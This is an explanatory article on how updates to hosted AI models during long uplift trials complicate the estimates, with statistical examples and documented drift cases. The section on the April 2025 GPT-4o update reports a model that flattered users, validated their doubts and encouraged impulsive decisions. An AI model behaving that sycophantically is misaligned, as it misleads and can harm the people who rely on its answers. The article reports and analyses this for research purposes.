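# Model version changes during multi-month AI uplift studies

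## Uplift studies and the ways a hosted model can change

A human uplift study measures how much access to an artificial intelligence (AI) model changes what people can do. Researchers set a task, let some people use the model, and compare their results with those of people who worked without it. Most of these studies are randomized controlled trials, the design medical researchers use to test drugs. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the results are increasingly used in decisions about releasing and regulating advanced models.

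A commercial AI model may change during a study, whereas a drug stays the same throughout a clinical trial. The model is usually hosted, meaning it runs on the provider's servers and people use it over the internet, so the provider can alter, replace or withdraw it while the study is under way.

### A simple design

Suppose a hundred chemists each agree to plan the same difficult experiment. A computer randomly assigns fifty of them to the AI arm, where they may use a chatbot and the internet. The other fifty form the control arm and may use only the internet. After two weeks, graders who do not know which chemists had the chatbot give every plan a score out of 100, which is the study's outcome. If the AI arm averages 61 and the control arm 54, the estimated uplift is 7 points.

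Random assignment lets readers credit the 7 points to the chatbot. If the chemists had chosen their own arms, the keener or more technically confident ones might have picked the AI arm and scored higher anyway. Random assignment spreads such differences roughly evenly across the two arms, and statistical tests show how large a gap chance alone could produce. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 153 novices in a laboratory.

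Uplift can be zero or negative. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports that experienced software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI in a trial it ran in early 2025. The word also has more than one meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI as using "uplift" for the gain from one model version to the next, which doesn't involve human performance.

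The design estimates the effect of having access to AI, which is weaker than the effect of using it. In March 2026 the AI company Anthropic began a trial that gave 400 social scientists two months of free access to Claude Code, a coding agent (a program that writes and runs code for the user). According to *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), 42% of them used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. The results of the other 58% still count in the AI arm's average, although they did not use AI for a task to which it is well suited.

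### Why studies of scientists take months

A study can recruit enough undergraduates in weeks, but trained scientists are fewer, busier and more expensive. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues had wanted to study AI in legal work but used law students because practising lawyers' time cost too much. Pay matters even to people who like the subject. When METR repeated its developer trial, it cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it believes the cut made participants harder to find and keep.

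An ethics board normally has to approve a study's protocol before anyone enrols, and a study of biology that could help someone cause harm may also need a security review. The protocol usually names the tools that participants will use, so the model can already be months old when the first participant starts.

The work itself also takes time. Cells take days to grow, and a failed experiment has to start again. Desk tasks can take months too. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten participants from outside the sciences spent two months on a series of written and multiple-choice biology tests. Outcomes that scientists care about can take longer still. In Anthropic's study, the social scientists with Claude Code started 14% more empirical projects over six months than the control group but did not submit or post more papers. The agent may do little for finished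 research, or six months may be too short for a new project to become a paper.

Enrolment makes a study even longer, because scientists join when they are free and rarely all at once. A study that enrols people from January to the end of April and asks each of them for three months of work runs for seven months, and the earliest participants finish before the last ones begin. Everyone uses the chatbot for three months, but some use it in winter and others in early summer, when the model behind it may be different.

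### What the control arm is allowed to use

In the chemists' example, the control arm works without AI, which is now a strange thing to ask of working scientists. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of the more than 600 scientists surveyed use some form of AI every day. With such a ban, the study would compare the AI arm with people who have given up part of their normal working method for the length of the study.

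Some participants will refuse to work without AI. In its second developer trial, which began in August 2025, METR asked participants to list the tasks they planned to do, then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers it surveyed said they left some tasks off the list because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR concluded that the trial was missing the people and tasks for which AI probably helped most, so its estimate was unreliable.

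Researchers can instead let the control group work as usual. Anthropic did this, and a quarter of its control group used AI to clean data. Such a trial measures what a coding agent adds to the AI people already have. This effect is smaller and more likely to change than the effect of having AI compared with having none.

Another option is to give everyone AI and vary which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a piece of machine-learning code run faster, using one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This design directly measures the newer model's advantage without requiring anyone to work without AI, but it cannot show how much either model helps compared with having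 no AI.

### The model and the system around it

A participant in the AI arm types a question and reads a reply, and several pieces of software lie between the two. The model proper is a very large set of numbers, its weights, which training has fixed. Around it sits a system that the provider can adjust without any retraining:

- The system prompt is a text of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's own message.
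- Safety filters, also called classifiers, screen questions and answers and can block them.
- Tools let the model search the web, run code or open files.
- A router decides which of several models gets the question.
- The interface determines what the user can see, attach and edit.

Any of these can change how useful the model is to a scientist. OpenAI released healthcare versions of several existing models on 24 November 2026, according to its *Changelog*. Each combines the original model with software for clinical questions and directs web searches to a dedicated index of medical sources. A doctor could get noticeably different answers from the ordinary and healthcare versions of the same underlying model.

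Routing can also give participants in the same study different models. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a March 2026 rule that moved paying ChatGPT users to a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, once they reached their usage limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The participants in an AI arm who used ChatGPT most would have been the most likely to spend part of the day on the smaller model.

How much of this a researcher controls depends on how participants access the model. Participants with ordinary chatbot accounts get whatever the provider is serving that day. Researchers can instead give participants a program that uses the API, the interface through which software sends requests to a hosted model. The program specifies the model and supplies the system prompt and tools. However, the research team has to build and maintain it, and it may not resemble what scientists use at work.

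### Snapshots and aliases

An API request can specify a model by snapshot or by alias. A snapshot is a particular version of a model that the provider promises not to retrain. An alias is a more general name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot at any time.

An alias and a snapshot can look alike. For Anthropic's older models, *Model IDs and versioning* lists claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 as a dated snapshot and claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias for the latest snapshot of that model. Anthropic dropped the dates starting with the next generation, so claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot. A research assistant who writes down "claude-sonnet-4-5" has therefore not recorded a fixed model, although "claude-sonnet-4-6" would identify one.

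Some aliases move often. OpenAI updated chat-latest, for example, four times between 24 June and 24 November 2026. It also changed what the alias stood for, from the newest of ChatGPT's quick-answering "Instant" models in June to the newest model available to paying subscribers in August.

Pinning a study to one snapshot fixes only part of the system. Anthropic keeps the weights the same under a given snapshot name, but reserves the right to change the router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the rules by which the software picks each next word from the model's predictions). It describes the resulting differences in behaviour as occasional and minor. That is probably accurate for most customers, but in a biology study a small adjustment to a safety classifier could determine whether participants get an answer at all.

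### Four kinds of change

In a **silent update**, the provider changes the model or the system without telling users. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning at the Standard and Light settings, a change listed in its release notes under 4 February. OpenAI had also accidentally shortened the Extended setting, which users select for hard problems, and it restored that setting on 4 February. For more than three weeks, a scientist could have chosen Extended, seen the usual model name, and received less reasoning than before. OpenAI could not have warned her at the time because it had not meant to change that setting.

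**Announced updates under the same name.** On 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced that it was revising GPT-5.5 Instant to make its answers easier to read, with fewer bullet points. It also removed canvas, a workspace for writing and code, from the model. The name did not change, so "GPT-5.5 Instant" in a study's records could refer to either version unless the records include a date. Bug fixes also belong in this group. Three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had impaired their reading of images and advised customers who work with images to rerun their evaluations.

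**New releases.** A provider releases a model under a new name and keeps the old one available for a time. OpenAI added new general-purpose models to its API on six dates between 9 July and 17 November 2026. In a chat product, a release may reach only some participants, so two members of the same AI arm could have different models available on the same day. When GPT-5.6 Sol arrived in ChatGPT on 9 July, OpenAI offered it on eligible paid plans but not to free users, and warned that availability might vary during the rollout. Whether a participant switches to the new model is partly their own decision, unless the study forbids it.

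**Retirements.** The provider withdraws a model, and users have to switch to another. OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, and conversations that had begun with them continued automatically on GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4 models. A participant halfway through a long project would have kept her earlier messages but received her next reply from a different model. The API follows a separate timetable. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, the API did not change. OpenAI classes API models as active, deprecated (still working, but with an announced end), or shut down (no longer accepting requests through the standard API).

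### Other things that change with the date

Two further trends run through the same months, and neither depends on the provider touching the model under study.

People get better at using AI as they learn which questions to ask, how much background to supply and when to distrust an answer. Some of this learning happens during the study and some happens before it, since a scientist who enrols in June has had longer to experiment with chatbots than one who enrolled in January. Among the quantitative social scientists Anthropic surveyed, regular use of coding agents rose from 20% to 40% between March and October 2026. Those figures measure use rather than skill, but people probably learned something from so much new use. Skill tends to build gradually, whereas a model update can change the answers overnight. This difference in timing helps to separate the effect of learning from the effect of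 the update, if someone recorded the date of the update.

AI is entering the tools that the control arm is allowed to use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, warns that search engines increasingly have AI built in and that AI-written text is spreading across the web. An internet-only control arm may therefore receive some AI help without breaking any rule, and probably more of it each year. Participants may also break the rules deliberately, since anyone can use a commercial chatbot after hours. Researchers can block AI services on a laptop that participants use for four hours in a supervised room, but they have much less control over a scientist who works for half a year in her own laboratory, on her own computer.

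## What a version change does to the estimated effect

If a provider replaces the model halfway through a trial, some people in the AI arm use the old version and others use the new one, but the study still produces a single estimate of uplift. To interpret it, a reader needs to know which effect the researchers wanted to estimate and how many people in each arm did their task before and after the change.

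### Potential outcomes

Statisticians define a treatment's effect on a person as the difference between two potential outcomes, the results that person would get with the treatment and without it. Suppose one of the chemists would score 66 on her experiment plan with the chatbot and 60 without it, so the chatbot's effect on her is 6 points. No study can observe this effect directly, because she writes her plan either with the chatbot or without it. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, as *A survey of methodologies on causal inference methods in meta-analyses* explains.

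A randomized trial can still estimate the average effect. If Y(AI) is a chemist's score with the chatbot and Y(control) is her score without it, the average effect is the average of Y(AI) − Y(control) over all hundred chemists. Because assignment was random, each arm's average score is a fair estimate of what all hundred would have scored in that arm.

This notation relies on the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), which the statistician Donald Rubin formulated. SUTVA requires that one person's treatment not affect another person's result, so a chemist who passes the chatbot's answers to a friend in the control arm violates it. SUTVA also requires the treatment to have only one version, and a model update threatens this second condition. If the provider updates the chatbot in May, the chemist might score 66 with April's version and 71 with May's, so Y(AI) no longer stands for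 one number. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* describes effect estimates in this situation as unstable.

Treatments outside computing often have versions too. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed. Some mothers continue for three months, others stop sooner, and some also use other milk, so the same "treatment" can lead to different infant weights. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, use surgery as their main example, because a patient's result may depend on the surgeon. They add a second entry to the notation to record the version. In this notation, a chemist has one potential outcome with version A of the chatbot, Y(AI, A), and another with version B, Y(AI, B).

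An update violates the one-version assumption only if it changes the outcome the study measures. Removing bullet points from a model's answers might change how long a chemist spends reading them without changing the quality of her plan. The two versions would then count as different treatments in a study of speed but the same treatment in a study of quality.

### One fixed model or whatever is current

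An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. When a chatbot changes during a trial, "the effect of the chatbot" could mean either of two estimands.

The fixed-model effect compares everyone using version A with everyone in the control condition. It is the average of Y(AI, A) − Y(control). A company deciding whether to release a particular model needs this effect for that model, and including results from its predecessor would only make the estimate harder to interpret.

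The current-access effect is the average of Y(AI, K) − Y(control), where K is the version each participant would have received on the date she did the task. A university deciding whether to buy chatbot subscriptions may care more about this effect, since it can't choose which version its scientists will get. VanderWeele and Hernan make the same point about a patient who can choose surgery but not the surgeon. The average result across surgeons is more relevant to her than the best surgeon's result.

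The two estimands also require different data. VanderWeele and Hernan prove that a randomized trial can estimate the current-access effect by comparing the averages of the two arms, even if nobody recorded who received which version. To estimate the fixed-model effect, researchers need to know which version each participant used. They also need a reason to believe that the people who used version A were comparable with those who used version B. Random assignment doesn't provide one, because it determines each participant's arm but not the version, which the provider chooses.

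The current-access effect is useful only while the changing product remains the same kind of thing. *Trials of Intervention Principles* (Mohr, Schueller and colleagues, 2015) addresses this problem for health apps, which developers often update during trials. It recommends writing down in advance the principle that a trial will test and allowing only updates that leave that principle intact. One example is MyFitnessPal, which helps people lose weight by having them set goals and log their food. Adding a barcode scanner made logging easier without changing the principle, but adding social networking features probably did change it, because they introduced a new source of motivation. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that helps scientists plan experiments remains the same treatment if it becomes more accurate, but arguably becomes a different one if it starts running their analyses.

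### A trial with 120 scientists

A made-up trial shows how far the two estimands can diverge. It enrols 120 scientists over six months, with ten joining the AI arm and ten joining the control arm each month. Each scientist attempts one task in the month she joins and either succeeds or fails.

Without the chatbot, 40% succeed. For the first four months the chatbot runs on version A, and 50% of the AI arm succeed. At the start of month five the provider moves everyone to version B, and the AI arm's success rate rises to 65%. Version A therefore adds 10 percentage points and version B adds 25. Eighty scientists took part before the update and forty after it, so the effect over the whole trial is

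(80 × 10 + 40 × 25) / 120 = 15 points.

A team that didn't know about the update would estimate an effect of 15 percentage points, since 33 of its 60 AI users succeeded (55%) and 24 of its 60 controls did (40%). Neither version has an effect of that size, but the team couldn't tell from those totals that the model had changed.

The estimate of 15 points is correct for current access during those six months, but it depends on the date the provider chose for the update. If the update had come at the start of month three, forty scientists would have taken part under version A and eighty under version B, and the effect would have been 20 points with the same models and scientists. The estimate is also a poor guide to month seven, when a new subscriber would get only version B and could expect a gain of 25 points.

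If the team knows the date of the update, it could split its data there and estimate each version's effect separately. Splitting makes the estimates less precise, as VanderWeele and Hernan point out. Only twenty scientists in each arm took part after the update. If their results exactly matched the example, the 95% confidence interval for version B would run from about −5 to 55 points, which is too wide to show that version B helps at all. Even the 15-point estimate from the whole trial has an interval from about −3 to 33. The percentages in the example are what many such trials would show on average, and a single trial of this size could easily miss the difference between the versions.

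### When the control arm changes too

Now suppose version B also reaches the control arm. From month five, it is built into the search engines and office software these scientists use every day. They benefit less than people with the full chatbot, but their success rate still rises from 40% to 52%.

The effect in the last two months is now 65 − 52 = 13 points, and the effect over the whole trial is (80 × 10 + 40 × 13) / 120 = 11 points. Version B is exactly as good as before, and only the comparison has changed. A reader who compared this trial with the earlier one might still conclude that the newer model helps scientists less.

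Controls in the last two months (52%) did slightly better than AI users in the first four (50%). A finding that a treatment beats the control always refers to the versions in use at the time, and VanderWeele and Hernan warn that some version of the control may still be better than some version of the treatment.

### When the arms do the task at different times

In the example so far, two-thirds of each arm did the task before the update, which made the arms' averages comparable. Suppose instead that the team had few chatbot licences at first. For the first four months, it assigned three scientists to the AI arm for every five in the control arm. Once it had more licences, it assigned three to the AI arm for every one in the control arm. Both arms still end up with 60 people.

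| | Months 1–4 | Months 5–6 | Whole trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI arm | 30 scientists, 50% succeed | 30 scientists, 65% succeed | 57.5% |
| Control arm | 50 scientists, 40% succeed | 10 scientists, 52% succeed | 42% |
| Difference | 10 points | 13 points | 15.5 points |

The raw difference of 15.5 points is larger than the effect in either period because more of the AI arm did the task after the update, when scientists in both arms did better. Half of the AI arm did the task then, compared with a sixth of the control arm. Comparing the arms within each period, then averaging the two differences weighted by the number of scientists in that period, gives 11 points again. The other 4.5 points come from the difference in timing between the arms.

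Medical statisticians know this error well. An article in the James Lind Library, an online collection on the history of fair tests in medicine, describes a trial of the drug preladenant in which the researchers added a high-dose group partway through and assigned it twice as many new patients as each of the other groups. After such a change, comparisons between groups are valid only among patients randomized over the same period. According to the article, researchers in many such trials wrongly analyse all the data together, as if the ratio had not changed. *Statistical consideration when adding new arms to ongoing clinical trials* states more generally that randomization limits this kind of bias when the ratio between the groups stays constant throughout enrolment.

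The error also fits VanderWeele and Hernan's theory, under which researchers can ignore versions when estimating the overall effect only if nothing influences both a person's treatment and the version she gets. In their numerical example, one of two health plans sends more of its members to surgery and more of its surgical patients to the less successful surgeon. Surgery truly raises the share of good outcomes by 28.6 percentage points, but a simple comparison of patients with and without surgery gives 27.1. Comparing patients within each plan gives the correct figure. In the licence example, the date has the same role as the health plan because it determines both the chance of being in the AI arm and the version of the chatbot. Researchers can correct for it by comparing people within periods or by including calendar time in a regression model.

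The chatbot may also affect when people finish, since AI users who hear that a better model is coming might put off the task until it arrives. Grouping people by finish date would then compare AI users who waited with controls who happened to be slow. Grouping them by the date of random assignment keeps the arms comparable, although the estimate then includes whatever people gained by waiting.

### What practitioners reported

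Paskov and colleagues give the best account of how people who run uplift studies see often-discussed problems like these. They invited 53 experts and, in July and August 2025, interviewed the 16 who agreed. They published a revised version of the paper in May 2026. Each interviewee had run an uplift study of a large language model or was running one at the time. The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomized trials with an AI arm and a control arm. Six were mainly about biology, and the median study had 110 participants, close to the size of the trial in the example.

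The sample is small, and most of it came from the same professional circle because the team found many interviewees by asking earlier ones for names. Ten of the 16 had worked on only one uplift study. Fourteen worked at institutions in the United States, and only one worked for an AI company, so the people best placed to know what providers change were almost absent. The paper doesn't report how many of the 16 studies went through a model change. The interviews are good evidence that researchers worry about such changes, but they don't reliably show how common the changes are.

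Paskov and colleagues sorted the problems by the kind of validity they threaten, and the 120-scientist trial offers a case of each:

- **Construct validity** concerns whether the things in the study match the words that describe them. Reporting the 15-point result as "the uplift from version A" would fail on this count, because a third of the AI arm used version B.
- Internal validity is about cause. The 15.5-point difference lacks it, since part of that difference comes from the dates on which people did the task.
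- A result has external validity if it carries over to other people, settings or outcomes. An estimate of 11 points might be sound for the six months of the trial and wrong for scientists at another institute where nobody's search engine has AI built in.

They also rated nine problems by how specific each is to language models. Only model changes during a study got the highest rating, "LLM-native", which they reserve for problems with weak or absent precedents in earlier trials. They reason that the provider can change the treatment without notice, and researchers often can't see which version they have.

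That rating looks too high. Mohr and colleagues had already described in 2015 the difficult choice researchers face when their app needs an update during a trial. They could keep testing a version they knew was flawed, change it without reporting the change, or report it and have readers question what the trial had tested. Those researchers controlled their own apps, but in a more recent trial the changes came from outside. *Designing and conducting interventional trials with passive-sensing applications on patient-owned smartphones* (Giuliani, Lopez-Perez and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 410 survivors of head and neck cancer, in which patients in the intervention arm used monitoring apps on their own phones. During the trial, Google discontinued the service that supplied the patients' step counts, and new versions of Android restricted app permissions. The team had to write replacement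 software and release several new versions of its apps while patients were still using them.

There is precedent for a technology company changing a treatment in the middle of a trial, but with language models the change can be hard to notice, which seems newer. A team notices when step counts stop arriving, but a chatbot with a stricter filter or a shorter reasoning time keeps answering under the same name. Paskov and colleagues' middle category, for problems that have precedents but that the standard remedies don't solve, would fit at least as well as the higher one they chose. They present the ratings as their own structured judgement, so moving this one down a category would not contradict any of their data.

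The most concrete account in the interviews comes from Expert N, a researcher working on a cybersecurity study. While N's team was designing an experiment, the publicly available models could run code and install software tools. Later the team began to get many more refusals from what N called "the same exact model". N concluded that the provider had updated it and that the earlier snapshot was no longer available. N warned that if a model were updated unnoticed during a three-month study, the study would be comparing things that aren't comparable.

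This is one person's recollection, without a count of refusals or a set of identical prompts sent before and after. The provider may have retrained the model, or it may have only tightened a safety filter in front of it. The team's own prompts may also have changed as its plans developed. The first two explanations have the same effect on a participant in a cybersecurity study, who asks a question and gets no help. But pinning the study to one snapshot would reliably prevent only the retraining.

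### Even and uneven changes

Paskov and colleagues argue that giving participants materially different versions at the same time threatens internal validity, because the treatment is no longer the same for everyone. If the model changes uniformly, as in a global update, internal validity may survive, provided the change affects participants symmetrically. The trial then estimates the effect of a changing system over a stated period (the current-access effect).

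In the example, the provider moved everyone to version B on the same day, when two-thirds of each arm had already done the task. With even enrolment, the 15-point result was a fair estimate for those six months. The 11-point result was also fair, as an estimate of what the chatbot added to the tools that controls had at the time.

However, in the trial with too few licences, everyone in the AI arm also had the same version on any given day, and the simple comparison was still wrong by 4.5 points. A global update is therefore not enough to protect internal validity. The proviso about symmetry must also cover timing, so that the share of participants who do the task before the update is the same in both arms. A team could overlook this even after confirming that every participant got the update on the same day.

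The warning about uneven changes is stricter than necessary for the current-access effect. In the earlier example with even enrolment and controls who succeed 40% of the time throughout, suppose the provider gives version B to only half of the AI arm in months five and six. The AI users in those months then succeed 57.5% of the time on average, 17.5 points above the controls, and the effect over the whole trial is (80 × 10 + 40 × 17.5) / 120 = 12.5 points. This is a valid estimate of what access was worth during a partial rollout, because random assignment still made the two arms comparable and VanderWeele and Hernan's proof doesn't require everyone in the AI arm to have the same version. Paskov and colleagues count any inconsistency in the treatment as a threat to internal validity, so the disagreement is partly about definitions.

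Uneven access seriously distorts comparisons between versions. Suppose participants can choose whether to switch, and the keener ten of the AI arm's 20 participants do. These ten would succeed 60% of the time with version A and 75% with version B. The other ten, who stay with version A, would succeed 40% of the time with it and 55% with version B. Version B therefore raises success by 15 percentage points in both groups. But comparing the switchers' 75% with the others' 40% makes the gain appear to be 35 points. The extra 20 points come from differences between the people who switched and those who didn't. The AI arm's average for those months is still 57.5%, and the comparison with the control arm is as sound as before.

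A staggered release can even help if the provider decides who gets the new version first for reasons unrelated to the users, such as server capacity or geography. Users of the two versions should then be otherwise similar, so the difference in their outcomes is a reasonable estimate of the newer version's advantage. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees thought that researchers were neglecting this opportunity and that it would take companies little effort, since they often release products in phases anyway.

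All of these calculations assume that each scientist does one task with one version. In a study where people work for three months, someone who joins in month three of the study would use version A for her first two months and version B for her third. She might spend that last month improving a plan she had drafted with the older model, so her result can't be attributed to either version alone. The version can also influence her weekly decision about whether to open the chatbot. For example, she may stop using it if version B refuses more of her questions. The estimated effect of having access is still valid, but an estimate of the effect of continued use is harder to defend. VanderWeele and Hernan note that when treatment varies over time, the version a person has had can distort the apparent effect of her later treatment, so researchers need to know which version she had and when.

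## Measured behaviour changes in deployed chatbots

A researcher can check whether a hosted model has changed by sending it the same questions on two dates and comparing the answers. The best-known attempt, from 2023, tested models that are long out of date, but the debate that followed still matters for anyone who measures such changes.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared OpenAI's March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. They sent identical prompts to each snapshot through the API. To limit chance variation, they set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to 0.1. Five of the tasks gave these results:

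| Task | Questions | GPT-4, March to June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying whether a number is prime (correct) | 1,000 | 84.0% to 51.1% | 49.6% to 76.2% |
| Counting "happy numbers", defined by sums of squared digits (correct) | 500 | 83.6% to 35.2% | 30.6% to 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions (answered directly) | 100 | 21% to 5% | 2% to 8% |
| Opinion survey (answered) | 1,506 | 97.6% to 22.1% | up 2 points |
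| Easy programming problems (code ran and passed as delivered) | 50 | 52% to 10% | 22% to 2% |

GPT-4 improved on two of the other three tasks and got worse on the third. Its score rose from 1.2% to 37.8% on questions that required combining several Wikipedia passages and by about 2 points on visual puzzles, but fell from 86.6% to 82.4% on questions from the US medical licensing exam. On that exam, 12.2% of its answers changed, so the June version corrected some old errors but made more new ones.

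Chen and colleagues ran an opinion survey twice on each version of GPT-3.5. The two runs disagreed on 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the versions, 27% of answers changed, so chance explains little of the difference.

The snapshots had separate names, so the update was not silent, but a study that requested the model by a general alias could have switched from one to the other partway through. Large changes were also not typical at the time. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT daily and monthly on questions from 21 language benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues describe most of the shifts it found as smaller than 5%.

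### Capability and behaviour

Many readers took the results to mean that GPT-4 was getting worse. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that the study had measured behaviour, not capability. A capability is something a model can do given a suitable prompt, while behaviour is what it does in response to a particular prompt. Models acquire their capabilities in a long, expensive first stage of training that companies don't repeat. Companies then regularly adjust behaviour with cheaper fine-tuning, so it can change a lot while capabilities stay about the same.

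Narayanan and Kapoor's main example was the prime-number test. In the first version of the study, all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have got full marks. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of these prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 switched in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four versions were guessing and were equally bad at the task.

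Chen and colleagues' revised test, shown in the table, uses 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still falls from 84% to 51%. The two teams probably got different results because they chose different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, and more than half of the composites in that range are even. A model that recognises even numbers and otherwise guesses "prime" would do well on this test and fail on Narayanan and Kapoor's. The March version correctly explained that 16,450 can't be prime because it is even. Recognising even numbers is a much smaller skill than testing for primes, but the June version, which called nearly every number composite, no longer showed it under the same prompt.

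The programming results support the critics more clearly. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, 70% of the June solutions passed, compared with 52% in March. Software that ran the answers directly would have failed, while a scientist copying code from a chat window would have ignored the marks and received better code.

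Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the behaviour changed, and that alone is enough to affect an uplift study. They point out that people learn by trial and error which prompts suit their work, and that those habits can stop working after an update. A participant who doesn't know that the model now needs a different prompt gets less help from it, even if it still has the capability.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

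OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes combined to cause this, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

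The update rolled out to all GPT-4o users in ChatGPT between Thursday 24 April and the following day. OpenAI didn't say how many people that was, but its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's total audience at 500 million people a week. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to soften the effect, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A participant who used "GPT-4o" every day that week could have worked with the old model, the new model, the new model with a revised system prompt, and the old model again.

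Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. Researchers running an uplift study could make the same mistake if they relied on participants' ratings to detect a change. Scientists might enjoy working with a chatbot that praises a weak experimental plan, and only the independent graders would see the effect.

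OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. The update was unusual mainly because it went so badly. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024, or about one every ten weeks. At that rate, a six-month study would span two or three such updates.

### The Claude bugs of August and September 2025

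Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the systems that serve its Claude models. This problem lasted longer than the one earlier that year and was harder to detect. Anthropic had not retrained the models, so pinning a study to one snapshot would not have protected it from the bugs.

The longest-lasting bug began on 5 August, when the router started sending some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that a routine change on 29 August, meant to spread traffic across servers, made the error much more common, and that it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

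Two more bugs appeared on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or syntax errors into code. The other sometimes made the software discard the most probable next word. This depended on unrelated conditions, so the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

User complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change. Its benchmarks had not detected the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company opened an investigation in the first week of September and credits detailed user reports. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and finished deploying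 the correction on 18 September.

If a trial had given 60 people Claude Code during those weeks, about 18 would have had at least one misrouted message, assuming they resembled other users. Some of those 18 would have been affected more than others, because the router tended to keep sending a person's follow-up messages to the same wrong server. The misrouting rate also varied by platform. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so two teams that both recorded "Claude Sonnet 4" could have tested noticeably different products.

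### Later changes, in 2026

The best-documented case from 2026 concerns Claude Code, the coding agent, and not the models behind it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a month of complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users were waiting a long time for answers. It explained this in the program, but most users kept the new default. It reversed the change on 7 April.
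- On 26 March, it released an update to discard the model's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, the program kept discarding it at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told the model to keep its final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more detail, and its comments between actions to 25. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance with the instruction in place, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

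Anthropic began looking into the complaints in early March, but at first it couldn't reproduce the problems through its own use of the program or its evaluations. After releasing the second change, it took more than a week to find and confirm the bug. Leaving a session idle triggered the bug, which helps explain the delay. Scientists often leave a session for an hour while they run an experiment or go to lunch, whereas an automated evaluation normally runs without a break.

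None of the three changes affected the API, so a study that had built its own program on the same models would have avoided them. Anthropic's trial of Claude Code with social scientists, which began that March, was probably affected. The company hasn't said what share of users each change affected.

According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 in long conversations twice, two months apart, using the same alias. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. The paper also criticises earlier drift studies, including the Kirgis study, for not stating how small a change they could have measured.

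Chatbot answers can also drift for reasons other than changes by the provider. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked several chatbots to score the same items twice a day in the weeks before the US midterm elections. Every model's answers differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day, by 0.08 to 0.20 points for presidential actions. After 25 days, the scores of four of the model configurations had moved by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points. For comparison, those configurations differed from other models by 0.67 to 0.88 points on the same day. The order of the items changed every day and the political news was also changing, and either could have moved the scores without a model update.

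### How an outsider can detect a change

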